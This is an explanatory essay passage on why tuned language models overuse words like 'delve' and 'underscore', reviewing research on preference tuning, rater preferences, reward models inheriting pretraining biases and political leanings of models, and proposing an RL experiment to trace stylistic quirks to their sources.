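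"Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in ChatGPT's abstracts, but at most 3.2 times per million in four collections of human writing (PubMed, arXiv abstracts, Wikipedia and a corpus of mostly news). ChatGPT was therefore not just matching the word's frequency in ordinary text, although nobody outside OpenAI can check the text it learned from.

Something after pretraining probably contributed. Juzek and Ward measured how unpredictable the human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten versions were to two versions of Meta's Llama 2. For the base model, the two sets were about equally unpredictable, scoring 1.616 for the human text and 1.633 for ChatGPT's. For the chat version, the scores were 1.051 and 0.886, so tuning had made ChatGPT's style more predictable to a model from another company. The scores cover all features of the text, so they don't show that the 21 words caused the difference.

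A second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), counted words directly. The base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model each continued the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 124.9 in the tuned one, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The base model had probably written "nuanced" only once, so the exact size of that increase means little. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used all but one of them more than the human authors had in the original second halves.

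This is good evidence that tuning made the words more common, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on preferences. Meta also fine-tuned the model on example responses, which could have contained the same words, much as GPT-5.5's examples contained goblins. Juzek and Ward consider preferences the most plausible cause, partly because no one has shown that fine-tuning on examples has this effect. Testing a version saved between the two stages would help to separate their effects. Meta's preference training for this model used DPO rather than RL, so the result is only indirect evidence about RL.

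### What raters preferred

Juzek and Ward also tested whether people like these words. In their first experiment, 201 people in India chose between two abstracts of the same paper, one with several of the 21 words and one with none. When the first sentence contained "delve", they tended to prefer the abstract without the words, by about 58% to 42%. They showed no clear preference in the other pairs. The participants may already have learned to associate "delve" with ChatGPT. The method also biased the test against the words, because it required ChatGPT to include a term such as "surpasses" even if it was irrelevant to the paper.

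For the second experiment, the researchers generated 500 versions of each abstract and picked pairs that naturally contained many or few of the words favoured by the tuned Llama. They removed versions with the most notorious words, including "delve". Because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries, the researchers recruited 400 people from countries where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. They excluded 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

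Even such a slight preference could matter, and raters would not need to notice that they had it. In the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a lead of about 0.096 points. By the odds formula, that lead multiplies the odds of an abstract full of these words by only 2.6 when β is 0.1, but by about 120 when β is 0.02.

The preference is less certain than it looks. The main test, which gave a p-value below 0.01, treats every rating as independent, although each person gave up to 20 ratings and the study used only 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It put the average preference at 0.524 with a z-score of 33.2, but that score measures the distance from zero, and an even split would be 0.5. The implied standard error is 0.524/33.2, or about 0.016, which puts the result only about 1.5 standard errors from an even split. Chance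 alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time.

### Whether "delve" came from African English

A popular theory is that ChatGPT uses "delve" so often because feedback workers in countries such as Nigeria taught it their own formal style. In a Guardian column, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, Hern (2024) pointed out that AI companies outsource feedback work to English-speaking countries where labour is cheap, and that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English.

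*Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) describes a different version of the theory. After the investor Paul Graham complained about "delve" in a message from a stranger, many of those who defended the word turned out to be Nigerian, and some people concluded that models had learned it from Nigerian text on the internet. The word would belong to the first term of the formula if it came from web text, and to the second if raters preferred it. Workers who wrote example answers could also have affected the first term.

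There is little direct evidence. Juzek and Ward looked for their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which samples English from many countries, and found no variety in which they were especially common. But most of its national collections have only about a million words, so a word normally used twice per million words would appear about twice in one. In a country that used the word twice as often, there would still be a 24% chance of finding it no more than twice. The corpus also covers many kinds of speech and writing, while Hern's claim was about business English. This result is therefore evidence against a very large difference between countries, but not against a moderate one.

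The experiment with mostly African raters can't settle the question either, because it left out "delve" and had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. If people there also preferred the wordier abstracts 52.4% of the time, African English would not explain the preference. Juzek and Ward suggest two other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the raters may have been ahead of a wider change in English. Alternatively, people from any country may treat certain words as a sign of quality when they are hurried and judging an unfamiliar subject.

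The overused words also changed between models. When Juzek and Ward repeated their 2024 test with GPT-4o-mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million words, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. This change would be unexpected if the overused words were a fixed set from one dialect. However, OpenAI may have changed its raters or tried to reduce the use of "delve", and the newer model worked from summaries that the older one had written.

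### What a reward model inherits

A reward model starts out as a language model, with associations from pretraining, so its preferences may not come from any of the people involved. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, each based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer.

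One developer had trained reward models on both Gemma and Llama using the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom". Across all ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma ones ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The researchers found the same difference in the pretrained models before any tuning.

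They then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. In tests with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap substantially, and even that did not close the gap between Qwen-based models and those based on Llama or Gemma.

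If a model produced the Nerdy reward, it could have given higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins in the same way. If pretraining had linked nerdy humour with fantasy creatures, training the reward model on a few thousand judgements about playfulness would do little to weaken that link, even if none of the judges liked goblins. A general language model that scored answers against a written description, with no preference training for the task, would rely on such associations even more.

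This is only a possibility, because Christian and colleagues studied values expressed in one-word answers. They believe that preference training deals effectively with style and tone, though they didn't test this. One of their own comparisons suggests that models can differ just as much in style. They compared the tuned language models directly, using for each token

$$\tfrac12(p+q)(\log q-\log p),$$

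where $p$ and $q$ are its probabilities in Gemma and Llama. The weight at the front keeps tokens that neither model would write from dominating the result. For the question about the greatest thing ever, the token that most distinguished Gemma was the pair of asterisks that starts bold text, which came ahead of "Love".

A developer could use the same measure to compare two releases under the same persona prompt. It would rank every token by how much its use had changed, so the developer wouldn't need to suspect words like "goblin" beforehand. The developer could then score the creature words with reward models trained on the same judgements but built on different base models, to see how much of any preference for those words came from the base model.

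### Models and their makers' opinions

The evidence that models resemble their makers is better for opinion than for style. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures. In a separate conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was. They used up to six languages per model to compare the effect of the language with that of the company's home region.

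American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. Models from the same country also differed when they answered in the same language. Among American models, Google's was more favourable to people associated with progressive causes, and xAI's to people associated with national sovereignty.

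The paper's title overstates the evidence. Buyl and colleagues didn't survey the people who built the models, and they say they didn't try to identify causes. A company's region also affects its training text, its raters, the laws it must obey and the customers it wants to please. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to xAI's than to Google's, which few people would have guessed from the companies' reputations.

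*It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon and a co-author, 2026) traces geopolitical bias in language models to post-training and finds that the language of the prompt amplifies it. The paper doesn't establish whose bias it is, which could come from the staff, from hired raters or from the example responses that a company chose. A company may also want its model to take certain political positions, or a government may require it to, while neither has an obvious reason to care whether a model mentions goblins.

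### An experiment that would separate the sources

Researchers could test directly whether the amplified traits come from developers by varying whose taste goes into the reward and keeping everything else the same. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for style, or one that varies only who writes the rubric or the persona prompt.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whose traits are amplified. They collected 27,375 ratings of model responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then fine-tuned models on the preferences of different social groups. The resulting models behaved differently, so the choice of raters can matter. But the ratings covered qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness, and the researchers did not track whether a model picked up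 a group's vocabulary.

A rubric reward makes it easier to see what to vary. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes it as

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,s(c_k,x,y),$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ its weight and $s$ the score that response $y$ gets on it. The people who write the rubric choose the criteria and weights, while the judges determine the scores. A taste for goblins could enter through either.

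Suppose the two communities are fantasy gamers who write software and keen gardeners. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Collect ordinary writing from both groups and list each group's marker words, which it uses much more often than the other. "Gremlin" might be on one list and "slug" on the other.
2. Ask each group to write a rubric for a playful and knowledgeable mentor, without showing them the lists.
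3. Have judges from each group compare the same responses under each rubric, which gives four sets of judgements.
4. Train four reward models from one base model, one on each set.
5. Run RL with each reward, using the same starting model, prompts and KL penalty, and repeat each run with several random seeds.
6. Count how many responses contain words from each list before and after RL, on prompts about neither games nor gardens.

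If the strong reading is right, the results for the two runs in which one group supplied both the rubric and the judges might look like these invented ones:

| Stage | Responses with gamers' words | Responses with gardeners' words |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 1% | 1% |
| After RL with the gamers' reward | 8% | 3% |
| After RL with the gardeners' reward | 2% | 9% |

Words from both lists become more common in both runs, perhaps because any reward for playfulness favours colourful words. But the odds of the gamers' words are 4.3 times as high under the gamers' reward as under the gardeners', and the odds of the gardeners' words are 3.2 times as high under the gardeners' reward as under the gamers'. This pattern would be hard to explain unless each group had passed on its own style. The two mixed runs, which pair one group's rubric with the other group's judges, would show whether the styles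 came through the rubric or the judgements.

If the gamers' words instead rose to 8% under both rewards, the preference for them would not be specific to the gamers. Both groups might share it, or it might come from the base model used to train the reward models. Retraining the reward models from a different base would help distinguish these explanations.

The difference between the groups' judgements might be small. In a test described in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), highly trained staff annotators and people hired from the general public compared the same 209 pairs of responses. Their verdicts matched in 70% of cases and were opposite in only 4.5%. In the rest, only one group judged the pair a tie. The experiment would therefore depend on RL turning a small difference in taste into a large difference in style, which is the effect proposed in the developer-origin claim.

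The training need not cost much. *Autorubric* (2026) describes 50 steps of RL on a 4-billion-parameter model, in which another language model judged the responses against rubrics for about $12. The largest gains were on criteria for style, phrasing and format. If each step used 32 prompts with eight responses each, the run produced 12,800 responses. A word that initially appears in 0.1% of responses would appear only about 13 times if its frequency didn't change, so researchers would need to choose more common markers or train for longer. Recruiting the two communities would probably cost far more than the computing.

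Such an experiment could show that a community's style can pass into a model through a reward, but not that this happened with the goblins. To test whether it did, OpenAI could count "goblin" and "gremlin" in staff messages from before late 2024, when the earliest known gremlin appeared in a user's chat, and compare the rates with those in similar messages at other software companies. It could also publish who or what scored the Nerdy responses, and have people outside the company judge pairs of responses that differ only in the creature word.
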